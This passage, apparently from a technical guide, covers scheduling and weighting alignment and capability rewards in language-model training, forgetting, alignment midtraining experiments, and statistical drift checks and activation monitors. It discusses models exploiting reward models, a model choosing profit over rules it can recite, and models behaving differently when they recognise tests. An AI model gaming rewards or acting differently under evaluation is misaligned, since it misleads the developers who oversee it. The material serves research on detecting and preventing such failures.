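The table gives the usual effects of raising each weight while holding the others fixed. Most experiments on alignment terms varied training time or the data mix, so they are indirect evidence about weights. The experiments on stability and novelty varied the strength of the term itself.

| Weight raised | Effect on alignment | Effect on capability | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|---|
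| Alignment | The measured score rises, but true quality may later fall. **Experiment**, with longer training | Little or no loss if the term is well aimed, and a clear loss if it mainly teaches refusal. **Experiment**, with different data | Responses may converge on whatever template the judge likes. **Experiment**, with longer training |
| Stability | Reward hacks that are rare in the reference model stay rarer, and the reference model's faults persist. **Argument** | Learning slows, and a strong penalty lowers accuracy. **Experiment**, though some large runs saw little effect | Variety already in the reference model lasts longer. **Experiment**, with mixed results |
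| Novelty | The policy finds more unusual responses, including reward hacks. **Argument** | Accuracy improves at a moderate weight and collapses at a high one. **Experiment**, on one small model | The policy solves more problems within several tries at a moderate weight, and fewer at a high one. **Experiment**, on one small model |

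## When each objective enters and whether earlier ones survive

A weight sets how much an objective counts while it is part of the reward. The developer also decides when each objective joins the reward and whether it stays. The table shows three schedules for an invented run with three objectives.

| Schedule | First third | Second third | Final third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Correctness, safety, clarity | Correctness, safety, clarity | Correctness, safety, clarity |
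| One after another | Correctness | Safety | Clarity |
| Cumulative admission | Correctness | Correctness, safety | Correctness, safety, clarity |

When every objective is present from the start, an easy one can dominate the early updates, as the length reward did in the GDPO experiments. Training on one objective at a time avoids this and lets the developer choose data and settings to suit each stage, but the reward then no longer includes earlier objectives. Cumulative admission keeps them in the reward, but scoring takes more compute as the list grows, and objectives that join late get less training. In a run of 600 updates, clarity would get only 200 under either of the lower two schedules.

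Real pipelines mix these schedules. In the worked plan, the KL penalty applies in both reinforcement learning stages, but the correctness reward ends when stage 4 begins. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which the developers train separate experts for science, coding and agent tasks in parallel, merge them, and finish with general reinforcement learning.

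### Why earlier abilities fade

Forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability during later training. The covariance law from Lu and Jiang gives one reason for it. While an objective is in the weighted sum, its own variance pushes its average score up. If the developer removes the objective, only its covariance with the remaining objectives still affects its average score, and that can push the score up or down.

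In the earlier example with five responses, one update with both weights at 0.5 lowered average alignment by about 0.005. If the developer drops the alignment term and leaves novelty at 0.5, the update lowers it by 0.015, and nothing in the reward opposes the decline. If the covariance between novelty and alignment had been positive, alignment would have kept rising without its own reward.

Whether an earlier objective survives a later stage depends on that stage's prompts as well as its reward terms. An update on coding problems also changes how the model responds to unsafe requests, because both depend on the same parameters. If the stage contains no unsafe requests, the training program never samples or scores responses to them, so keeping a refusal reward in the sum does little good.

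A KL penalty gives some protection against forgetting, and *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) warns that the common practice of weakening or removing it may make the problem worse. But if the reference model predates the stage that taught an ability, the penalty pulls the policy back toward a model that lacks that ability. Replaying earlier training data is a more direct protection. For example, the *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing general instructions from the first fine-tuning stage into the second at a fixed ratio.

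Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is in reinforcement learning. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that training on a second domain typically lowered scores on the first. Training on the first domain could also limit what the model gained from the second, which the paper calls rigidity. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained on five environments in sequence did about as well as agents trained on all five together, across different orders.

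*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) offers an explanation that fits both results. Many rewards encourage the same behavior, such as avoiding invented facts, so training on one domain often helps the others. Forgetting is likely when a new reward sharply conflicts with an old one and their prompts are similar, for example when one stage rewards short answers and another rewards detailed steps. In terms of the covariance law, these are the cases with strongly negative covariance.

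The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) finds that extensive SFT overwrites what a model learned through reinforcement learning. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in robot-control models trained on a sequence of tasks. This result required reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, a large pretrained model, and updates confined to a small set of added parameters. Removing any one of these brought the forgetting back.

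### Choosing an order

Training on one task can help or harm performance on another, so the order of stages can change the final model. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) measured this transfer between pairs of social-reasoning environments and used the results to choose an order. That order scored higher than a random one (0.584) and one designed to work against transfer (0.562). Later stages also improved performance on the first task, calendar scheduling, even though they no longer rewarded it. The final model scored 0.742 on that task, compared with 0.540 for a model trained on it alone.

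*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) concludes that the best training order depends on how the particular model behaves and learns. The developers of the first Nemotron-Cascade run RLHF early and specialized domains such as mathematics and coding later, so that generic behaviour does not overwrite specialized skill. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last in Rufus-Air because its reward is the easiest to exploit. The Nemotron-Cascade 2 developers combine domains that do not conflict into one stage, then use distillation to recover scores that fell during training. However, *ACLArena* finds that recovering one ability in a shared model can degrade others.

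### Admitting one objective at a time

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, tested a form of cumulative admission in August 2026. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts and 15 preference dimensions, including accuracy, creativity, candor and ethical compliance. A much larger Qwen model scored each response on every dimension, and the training program rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The method, also called STAGE, has five steps:

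1. The policy trains on all 15 dimensions for 50 updates. This probe records how much each average score rises, relative to where it started, and how much the score fluctuates.
2. The program ranks the dimensions from hard to easy. A dimension is hard if it gained little or fluctuated a lot, and the two count equally.
3. The main run begins with the hardest dimension alone. Once several are active, those on which a response scores poorly get more weight in that response's reward.
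4. After each update, the program measures how far each active dimension's average score is below its best in the current stage. One test requires every shortfall to be small at that moment. The other requires each dimension's shortfalls to add up to a small total over a recent window.
5. When both tests pass, or when the stage reaches a maximum length, the program admits the next dimension and keeps all the earlier ones.

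Suppose creativity averages 0.50, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.55 over the first four updates of a stage, giving shortfalls of 0, 0, 0.02 and 0.01. Suppose also that the limits are 0.015 for a single update and 0.05 for the window. The third update then fails the single-update test, and the fourth passes both tests.

The first update in a stage would also pass, because its score is automatically the best so far. Under the paper's formulas, both tests therefore pass immediately in every stage, so the actual program presumably waits for some minimum number of updates. A dimension that is still improving fast also passes if it sets a new best at every update. The tests therefore detect recent losses, but as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, they do not detect whether the policy has finished learning a dimension.

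In the probe, creativity, reasoning quality and numerical sensitivity were the hardest objectives. Helpfulness, clarification, question answering and ethical compliance were the easiest, so they entered last. Ranking by difficulty does not account for the harm a failure would do, so a safety objective can get the least training because it improves quickly.

Tong and colleagues tested the finished models on 16 benchmark columns not used in training, and OpenAI's GPT-5-chat judged the results. They repeated the comparison with Llama3-8B, a larger model from another family.

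| Schedule | Average, Qwen3-0.6B | Average, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.78 | 52.38 |
| All at once, one overall score from the judge | 39.32 | 57.59 |
| All at once, equal-weight sum of 15 scores | 39.18 | 56.71 |
| One after another, easy to hard | 6.63 | 23.05 |
| One after another, hard to easy | 5.23 | 14.83 |
| Cumulative admission (STAGE) | 44.81 | 62.93 |

They also varied the maximum stage length on the smaller model. Limits of 15, 30 and 100 updates gave averages of 42.47, 44.50 and 45.23, as scored by the judge used in training. GPT-5-chat scored the model with the limit of 100 at 44.81. With a limit of 15, all the dimensions are active by about update 220 of 600, so the run trains on all of them at once for most of its updates. The rising averages are consistent with a benefit from adding dimensions more slowly, although most of the gain came from raising the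 limit from 15 to 30.

The main run used the limit of 100. At most five stages of that length fit into its 600 updates before the last dimension enters, so the two tests must have triggered at least nine of the 14 admissions. Tong and colleagues do not report the actual number.

### How much of the gain comes from timing

The collapse of the sequentially trained models is weak evidence of forgetting, because they had probably stopped giving usable answers. They scored about 5% on several benchmarks where each answer is one of two labels. The untrained Qwen model scored about 50% on these, the score expected from guessing, and a model that had only forgotten its earlier preferences could still have guessed.

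Their training also differed from the schedule in the table at the start of this section. Tong and colleagues adapted an existing method by splitting the data by source into 15 parts to stand in for the 15 dimensions, although they list only ten sources. A sequential run with the same reward scores, prompts and algorithm as STAGE would be a fairer comparison.

STAGE's lead over training on everything at once is more believable but narrow. On the smaller model, all of it comes from two columns of the OR-Bench test. One covers toxic prompts, and the other covers harmless prompts that are hard to tell from unsafe ones, where a model scores well by not refusing. Without these columns, STAGE averages 40.3 and the all-at-once model 40.7. On Llama3-8B, STAGE still leads by 1.1 points without them. Better handling of such prompts is valuable, but it is not a general improvement.

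Much of that gain may come from the weights rather than the timing. The next table shows the effect of adding the parts of the method one by one, again for Qwen3-0.6B.

| Version | Average of all 16 | OR-Bench, toxic | OR-Bench, harmless but hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, one overall score | 39.32 | 54.32 | 5.45 |
| Adaptive weights only | 38.13 | 88.24 | 51.47 |
| With both tests added | 42.22 | 89.62 | 52.92 |
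| With the order from the probe added (full STAGE) | 44.81 | 88.95 | 63.92 |

The version with adaptive weights alone already achieves most of the OR-Bench improvement. Tong and colleagues say they have not run a comparison using adaptive weights with all objectives active, so it is unclear how objectives entered the reward in that version. They also did not try a random or reversed order under the same controller, or a fixed timetable without the tests. The order from the probe appears to add 2.6 points, but another order might have done as well.

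The paper is inconsistent about which judge scored these versions. Its text attributes the scores to the judge used in training, but the average for full STAGE matches the GPT-5-chat figure. The two judges differ by only 0.4 points on that model, so confusing them would not change the ranking.

Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, since every result comes from one run. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.998 across the benchmarks, but both judges scored the same trained models, so their agreement cannot show whether a second run would give similar results.

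### Letting learning progress set the schedule

Zhi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, released in April, keep every objective in the reward and shift the emphasis as the policy learns. They used GRPO with eight rewards, all scored by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 5,760 prompts from real conversations. Every four updates, the program calculates a reliable gain for each reward:

$$Q = (\mu_{\text{new}} - 0.1\,\sigma_{\text{new}}) - (\mu_{\text{old}} - 0.1\,\sigma_{\text{old}}),$$

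where $\mu$ is a running average of the reward and $\sigma$ a running standard deviation. It multiplies the reward's weight by $e^{3Q}$ and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If an average rises from 0.60 to 0.65 with no change in spread, the weight grows by a factor of 1.16 before rescaling.

The program then adjusts how much each category of prompt counts. For coding, knowledge questions, text transformation and creative writing, it measures how widely responses to the same prompt differ on each reward. A category counts for more if its responses differ widely on rewards that currently have high weights, since those responses give the policy more to learn from.

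On seven benchmarks, SPARD averaged 50.0 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 48.5 for equal fixed weights. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 63.7 and 62.2. The experiments that removed one part at a time covered five of these benchmarks, and the next table shows averages over those five.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 55.9 | 67.0 |
| Only the reward weights move | 56.5 | 67.4 |
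| Only the data weights move | 57.2 | 68.6 |
| Both move | 58.0 | 68.9 |

On both models, changing the data helped more than changing the reward weights. The gain also shrank on a 32-billion-parameter model, where SPARD scored only 0.2 points higher than equal weights on the same five tests. *MRACL* (Liu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) schedules only the data, choosing training samples by their scores on several rewards, and reports faster training.

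SPARD's changing data weights also suggest a natural order of learning. Text transformation had the most weight at the start, code peaked early, and knowledge questions and creative writing gained weight later. Zhi and colleagues conclude that models learn constrained, checkable tasks sooner than open-ended ones.

The weight rule has a drawback for alignment because an objective that gets worse has a negative gain and loses weight. If an alignment score fell from 0.60 to 0.55, its weight would shrink by a factor of 0.86 before rescaling, although a developer would probably want to raise it. STAGE instead gives more weight to objectives with low scores, but this can direct training toward an objective that the policy cannot improve. Neither rule guarantees a minimum score, so an explicit floor is still needed for that.

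### Delaying an unreliable reward

*Engineering and algorithmic interventions for multimodal post-training at Microsoft scale* (Challapally, 2026) gives a practical reason to delay some objectives. Challapally leads post-training research for agents in Microsoft's Copilot products. In one project, the total reward climbed steadily while the agents became less robust and failed more often at long tasks. The team took two weeks to notice. They tried a standard remedy that encourages varied responses, but training kept reinforcing the wrong behaviours.

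The team then separated the rewards that a program can check, such as correct tool syntax, from evaluators' preferences about tool choice and response quality. It used only the checkable rewards for the first 30% of training, then phased in the preferences. It applied a KL penalty whenever the policy's entropy fell below a set level, so that the policy still produced varied responses when the preference reward was introduced.

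The timing took some trial and error. With a 10% delay, the policy specialized before the preference signal became informative, while a 50% delay left it training too long on objectives it had already mastered. Challapally thinks the general rule is to introduce signals in order of reliability. The evidence is an engineer's account of production systems, with illustrative charts instead of the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check how much the delay contributed.

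The same team found that starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them did not help, because the policy had already lost behaviours that long tasks require. Agents trained on tasks of up to 6 steps succeeded 25% of the time at that length but only 8% at 25 steps. Mixing lengths from the start gave success rates between 22% and 32% at every length tested. A developer can therefore delay introducing a noisy reward, but delaying a kind of task may cause the policy to lose behaviours that it cannot easily recover.

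Challapally also describes a reward that the team deliberately phased out. Agents were doing subtasks one by one when they could have run them in parallel, so the team added a bonus for parallel work and gradually reduced it to zero. This makes sense when the remaining task reward favours the new behaviour, because training then continues to reinforce it. An alignment term is a poor candidate for removal unless the other rewards also favour aligned behaviour.

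### When later data overrides an early lesson

Some developers try to teach alignment before the reward stages begin. In alignment midtraining, a base model continues pretraining on documents that describe the principles it should follow. Developers hope these principles will guide the model in situations that later training never covers. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether what the model learns this way survives later training.

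Their main test, Dispatch, is set in a fictional trading world where the model assigns crews to voyages. The model can follow either of two motives, the Charter or Coin. The Charter is a set of fairness rules, applied without regard to price, that exclude unqualified crews and then favour those with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. Coin is to choose the cheapest crew and so maximize profit.

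Baines and colleagues used Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters and GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion. Each model trained on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of midtraining text, followed by standard instruction training. In most runs, half of the midtraining text was ordinary documents. The model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. The final test used cases where the motives led to different choices.

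For a second set of models, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases that clearly favoured one motive. The table gives the percentage of Charter choices by GLM-4.5-Air after 190 million tokens of midtraining.

| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour Coin | 2% favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the Charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| Unrelated | 37 | 5 | 77 |
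| About Coin | 5 | 0 | 38 |

With ambiguous examples, midtraining on the Charter raised Charter choices by 53 points compared with midtraining on unrelated documents. After the 164 conflicting examples, the difference was 8 points. The paper variously gives their total size as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens, but even the largest figure is less than a thousandth of the midtraining text. Increasing midtraining from 190 million to 1 billion tokens raised Charter choices after the conflicting examples only from 13% to 17%.

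The imbalance is less surprising than it looks from the token counts, because the other 98% of examples fitted both motives equally well, and the 164 conflicting examples were the only task examples that distinguished between them. But real training data could easily have the same structure, with thousands of examples that don't bear on a principle and a few that reward breaking it.

Midtraining also generalized weakly to rules that later training left out. When GLM-4.5-Air learned the task from examples that required five of the Charter's seven rules for choosing a crew, it followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% after unrelated midtraining. For the larger Gemma 3 model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the midtraining documents only described those two rules, without worked examples.

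Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of Charter midtraining even without conflicting examples. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma 4 model with GRPO on ambiguous assignments, without written reasoning. Afterwards, Charter midtraining made a difference of only 8 points, and most choices favoured profit. In a variant with written reasoning, the model often reasoned about the Charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

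The GLM model trained with 2% conflicting examples still gave correct answers about the rules, and answers that favoured rule-following over profit, about as often as the model trained only on ambiguous examples. The two models differed only when they had to assign crews.

These experiments cover a few open models in artificial settings, mostly with one training run per condition. Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods, but they also cite conflicting results from those developers. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) found that some effects of training on documents about a constitution persisted through reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that midtraining effects tended to disappear during reasoning training.

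### Placing alignment early, late or throughout

Early alignment training can influence how a model interprets later examples that leave the model's motives open, but this influence is fragile if later data or rewards favour something else. Kang and colleagues' computer-use agent kept nearly all its earlier safety gains through a capability stage, but that stage was gentle and its ordinary tasks gave the agent little reason to behave unsafely.

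If alignment training comes last, no later stage can overwrite it, and by then the policy may be capable enough for a noisy preference reward to be useful. But it also has the least time to change the model, and it can erode capabilities built in earlier stages. If the model has already learned to exploit rewards, a short final stage may have to undo habits that an earlier reward could have prevented.

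Keeping the alignment objective throughout training is the most direct protection against forgetting. Jagadeesh and colleagues' OpenAI experiment, in which trait conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, shows that this need not reduce capability. However, it requires more judging, and prolonged training against a flawed judge risks overoptimization. No study described here compares early, late and continuous alignment training with the same model, data and total amount of training, so the case for continuous training rests partly on how forgetting works.

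In the worked plan, stage 2 teaches refusals, but stage 3 rewards only correctness and includes no unsafe requests. The developer could reserve a small share of stage 3 for unsafe requests and harmless requests that resemble them, scored by the safe-behaviour reward, and raise that share in stage 4. Stage 4 should also keep some mathematics and coding problems with their correctness checks, because the three-point margin in the stage 3 targets allows for forgetting but does not prevent it. The developer should also search both stages' data for cases where breaking a rule earns a higher reward, since such examples were enough to change the model's behaviour in Dispatch 164.

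## Checking for drift at the end of each stage

Drift is a change in behaviour away from what the developer intended, measured between checkpoints. To detect it, the developer freezes a set of test prompts and a baseline checkpoint, runs the same tests after every later stage, and compares the results one objective at a time. The developer then uses the stage gate's rules to make a decision based on the comparison. These rules should be written before the developer sees any results, because the developer may be tempted to excuse a bad score after a stage has used weeks of computing.

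In the worked plan, the stage 2 checkpoint is a natural baseline because it is the first that follows instructions. The table shows invented results, in percent, for a check at the end of stage 4.

| Measure | Stage 2 (baseline) | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61 | 78 | 76 | At least 75 | Pass |
| Coding | 56 | 73 | 71 | At least 70 | Pass |
| Unsafe requests refused | 82 | 79 | 91 | At least 90 | Pass |
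| Hazardous chemistry | 26 | 27 | 27 | At most 30 | Pass |
| Harmless requests refused | 2 | 3 | 4 | At most 5 | Pass |
| Same measure, change in one stage | | +1 | +1 | At most +1 | Pass |
| Same measure, change since baseline | | +1 | +2 | At most +1.5 | Fail |

Only the last rule catches a growing habit of refusing harmless requests, which a single overall score would probably miss too. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful medical advice and tested seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest, which measures how often the model declines resources or influence that its task does not need, fell by about 18.

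### Choosing baselines and tests

Comparing a checkpoint with the previous one shows which stage caused a change, while comparing it with the original catches changes that build up across stages. Suppose the rate of safety violations starts at 2% and each of ten stages raises it by one percentage point. If each rise goes undetected or is allowed, the rate reaches 12%. With 500 prompts per checkpoint, a comparison of neighbouring checkpoints has only about a 26% chance of detecting the first rise, from 2% to 3%. After three stages, a comparison with the original has about an 83% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 5%. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a framework for monitoring models that improve their own answers, measures drift from the starting point for this reason.

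A baseline can itself be faulty, so a gate also needs absolute floors and ceilings. The developer may also need a control run to find the cause of a change. When Kaplan fine-tuned the Qwen model on correct medical advice, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 points with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A developer who compared only the original model and the one fine-tuned on harmful advice would have blamed that advice for a loss that harmless training also causes. For a training stage, the equivalent control is a run of the same length without the suspect data or reward.

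The tests must differ from the training reward, because a policy that exploits a reward model gets higher scores from it. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on a single reward, CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its prompt. After 400 updates, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, and the score from ICT, another model of text-image match, had risen by 6.2%. But the scores from HPS and HP, two models of human preference, had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. A gate that used CLIP or ICT would have passed this checkpoint, so a test can miss the same problems as the reward even when it uses a different model. STAGE's stability tests, described earlier, would not help either, since they measure whether reward scores hold steady, not whether they are correct.

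Kaplan argues that a judge does not have to be more capable than the model it tests, because errors it makes both before and after training cancel in the comparison. This is reasonable for a judge that played no part in training. But when a policy trains against a judge, its responses shift toward that judge's errors, so the errors no longer cancel, as happened in the earlier experiments with rubrics.

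### How many prompts a check needs

A check needs enough prompts to separate a real change from chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number. For a violation rate that rises from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with separate prompts for the two checkpoints and a test that looks only for a rise, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

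Here $n$ is the number of prompts per checkpoint. Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.645 gives a one-sided 5% level, or a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Setting $z_\beta$ to 0.842 gives 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,000 prompts.

| What the check should detect | Prompts per checkpoint |
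|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,000 |
| 2% to 3%, with 90% power | 4,200 |
| 2% to 4% | 900 |
| 2% to 5% | 460 |
| 2% to 12% | 80 |

The developer needs fewer prompts if they run the same ones on both checkpoints and compare the two responses to each. Suppose the old checkpoint commits a violation on 2% of prompts, and the new one repeats three-quarters of those violations and commits new ones on another 1.5% of prompts. The checkpoints then differ on only 2% of prompts, and about 1,230 prompts are enough. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever possible.

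All these figures depend on the prompts being independent. If a test includes several related questions, each one adds less information. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) was three times as large as the one calculated by ignoring the grouping. A test with that much overlap needs nine times as many questions to match the precision of a test with independent questions. In Kaplan's tests, which worded each question six ways, the overlap multiplied the variance by up to three.

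Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces the noise from the model's randomness. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Beyond that, more answers help little, because the choice of questions still contributes noise.

A better judge may help even less. In Kaplan's comparisons of self-interest, scoring errors accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation, and most of the rest came from the model's randomness. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest shift in self-interest the test could reliably detect was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions, so detecting a one-point shift would take about 300 questions even in a favourable case.

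### False alarms and clean results

A gate usually applies many tests, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. With twenty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Lowering the level of each test to 0.25% brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but detecting a rise from 2% to 3% then takes about 6,500 prompts per checkpoint.

Another option is to repeat any failed test on fresh prompts and act only if it fails again. This also keeps the overall false alarm rate near 5%, but if each test has 80% power, the pair detects a real rise only 64% of the time. For safety limits, where a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, the developer could pause training after the first failure and run the second test before resuming.

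Corrections of this kind can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing model evaluations, re-analyzes a public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not statistically significant after correction.

Finding no violations in a check only puts an upper bound on the violation rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% when $p = 3/n$. So 300 trials without a violation rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

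When a test detects no change, the developer should report how large a change it could have missed. One of Kaplan's comparisons found a drop of 1.2 points, with an interval that ruled out changes larger than about 3 points. That result would support a gate with a 5-point margin but not one with a 1-point margin.

Testing an unchanged model twice directly measures the noise. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings, and the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The unmodified model's scores also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A developer should therefore rerun the baseline alongside each new checkpoint, on the same server, rather than rely on a stored score.

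### Testing with reasoning on and off

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before answering, and users or operators can often shorten or disable this step. A check run at only one setting may miss drift that appears at another. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in self-interest score compared with a copy trained only on correct answers.

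| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

At a harmful share of 75%, the model looks unchanged with reasoning on but is 30 points worse with it off. In another experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning shrank the drop at this share from 21 points to 5. The model's reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it was not reaching misaligned conclusions and then hiding them. Perhaps reasoning helps because the training examples contained none and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. The result comes from one small model, and larger models might behave differently, but testing with reasoning both on and off takes little extra work.

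### Comparing responses and internal activations

Behaviour scores only cover behaviour that someone thought to test. A developer could find other changes by comparing the distributions of responses from different checkpoints, using measures such as response length, refusal rate, entropy or KL divergence. These measures show that something has changed, but rarely whether the change is bad.

Ba and colleagues tried to detect reward hacking from such statistics, using 50 images for one prompt at each of five checkpoints. Human experts judged that the generator had begun exploiting HPS by update 200. The KL divergence rose sharply at that point for all four rewards, so it did not identify the faulty one. By update 300 it had fallen back to roughly its earlier level, although the hacking continued. The average scores would have pointed to the wrong reward, because CLIP's average fell from 0.29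 to 0.16 by update 500, a much larger relative drop than HPS's.

Developers with access to a model's parameters can also compare its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Anthropic introduced persona vectors for this purpose in August 2025. Each vector is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method can find such a direction automatically from a written description of the trait. Moving the activations along the direction strengthens the trait, and moving them the other way suppresses it. Adding the vector during fine-tuning can also prevent an unwanted shift toward the trait, because the model no longer has to move in that direction to fit the data.

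Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, apply a similar idea to checkpoints. For each of seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, they run 30 questions under five instructions that encourage the trait and five that oppose it. Subtracting the average activation under the opposing instructions from the average under the encouraging ones, then scaling the result to length 1, gives the trait's direction $d$. If $\bar h_0$ is the original model's average activation on 115 neutral prompts and $\bar h_k$ is checkpoint $k$'s, the drift along that trait is

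$$\Delta s_k = (\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d.$$

For example, if a model had only two activations and they moved from (2, 1) to (3, 1.5), the drift along the direction (0.6, 0.8) would be 1. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer.

A statistical model then predicts the rate of misaligned responses from the seven drifts, and the monitor flags any checkpoint with a predicted rate above 6%. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and checked them every 10 updates. On 468 checkpoints from datasets not used to build the monitor, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, or about four misses and five false alarms. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm by the time the rate measured in behaviour tests passed 6%.

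These results cover supervised fine-tuning, so they may not carry over to reinforcement learning, and the monitor may need recalibration when the model or training method changes. Harmless training can also shift the readings. In Kaplan's experiments with the same method, fine-tuning on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading by about twice the additional shift from harmful advice. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift. Activation readings are therefore better for triggering a full set of behaviour tests than for deciding whether a checkpoint passes.

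Behaviour tests have a weakness that activation readings partly avoid, since some models recognize tests and may behave differently during them.

### Testing the reward model on new responses

A reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar responses, so the developer should retest it after each stage. The developer can sample pairs of the policy's new responses, ask people which is better, and measure how often the reward model agrees with them. Detecting a fall in agreement from 75% to 70% takes about 1,000 pairs per checkpoint, by the same formula as before. Collecting these human judgments is probably the most expensive part of the check.

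Ba and colleagues measured how often reward models agreed with human preferences in two existing datasets. CLIP agreed 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP each 88%. The image generator later exploited the two least accurate models, CLIP and HPS, but HPS failed first despite being more accurate than CLIP. Accuracy on existing data may therefore help identify which rewards need watching, but it cannot replace a test on the new policy's outputs.

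### SAHOO's Goal Drift Index

Sahoo and colleagues combine four measures of change into a single number, the Goal Drift Index. Each measure compares a model's current responses with its original ones. The last two columns show an invented example.

| Component | What it compares | Weight | Example value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Meaning, as the distance between the embeddings of the two responses | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.038 |
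| Distributional | The spread of recent embeddings, as the least movement needed to turn one set into the other | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.116 |
| Structural | Length, line count, lists and code blocks | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.105 |
| Lexical | How often each token appears | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.036 |
| Goal Drift Index | | | | 0.295 |

The weights and the threshold come from a calibration run in which people label responses as drifted or not. The program chooses the weights that best separate the two groups. It then chooses the threshold with the highest F1 score, a measure that balances missed drift against false alarms. This threshold was 0.44, so the example would pass. The method allows a different threshold for each kind of task, but the reported results use 0.44 throughout.

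Two further checks run alongside the index. The first counts how many explicit constraints a response satisfies, such as being valid Python or not inventing facts. The second estimates the risk of regression, meaning a return to lower quality. It fits a straight line to past quality scores, predicts the next score $\hat Q$, and calculates

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{Q_{\max} - \delta - \hat Q}{\sigma}\right),$$

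where $Q_{\max}$ is the best score so far, $\delta$ is the smallest loss that matters, $\sigma$ is the past variation, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve. If the best score is 0.80, the predicted score is 0.78, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\sigma$ is 0.04, the risk is about 23%. The process halts if the drift index or the regression risk passes its threshold, or if a response satisfies none of its constraints.

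Sahoo and colleagues tested this on 189 tasks with Qwen3-8B, using up to 20 cycles of improvement per task.

| | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Invented facts accounted for 91 of the 170 violations. The halting rule is lenient here because a response that breaks one constraint but satisfies another does not stop the process.

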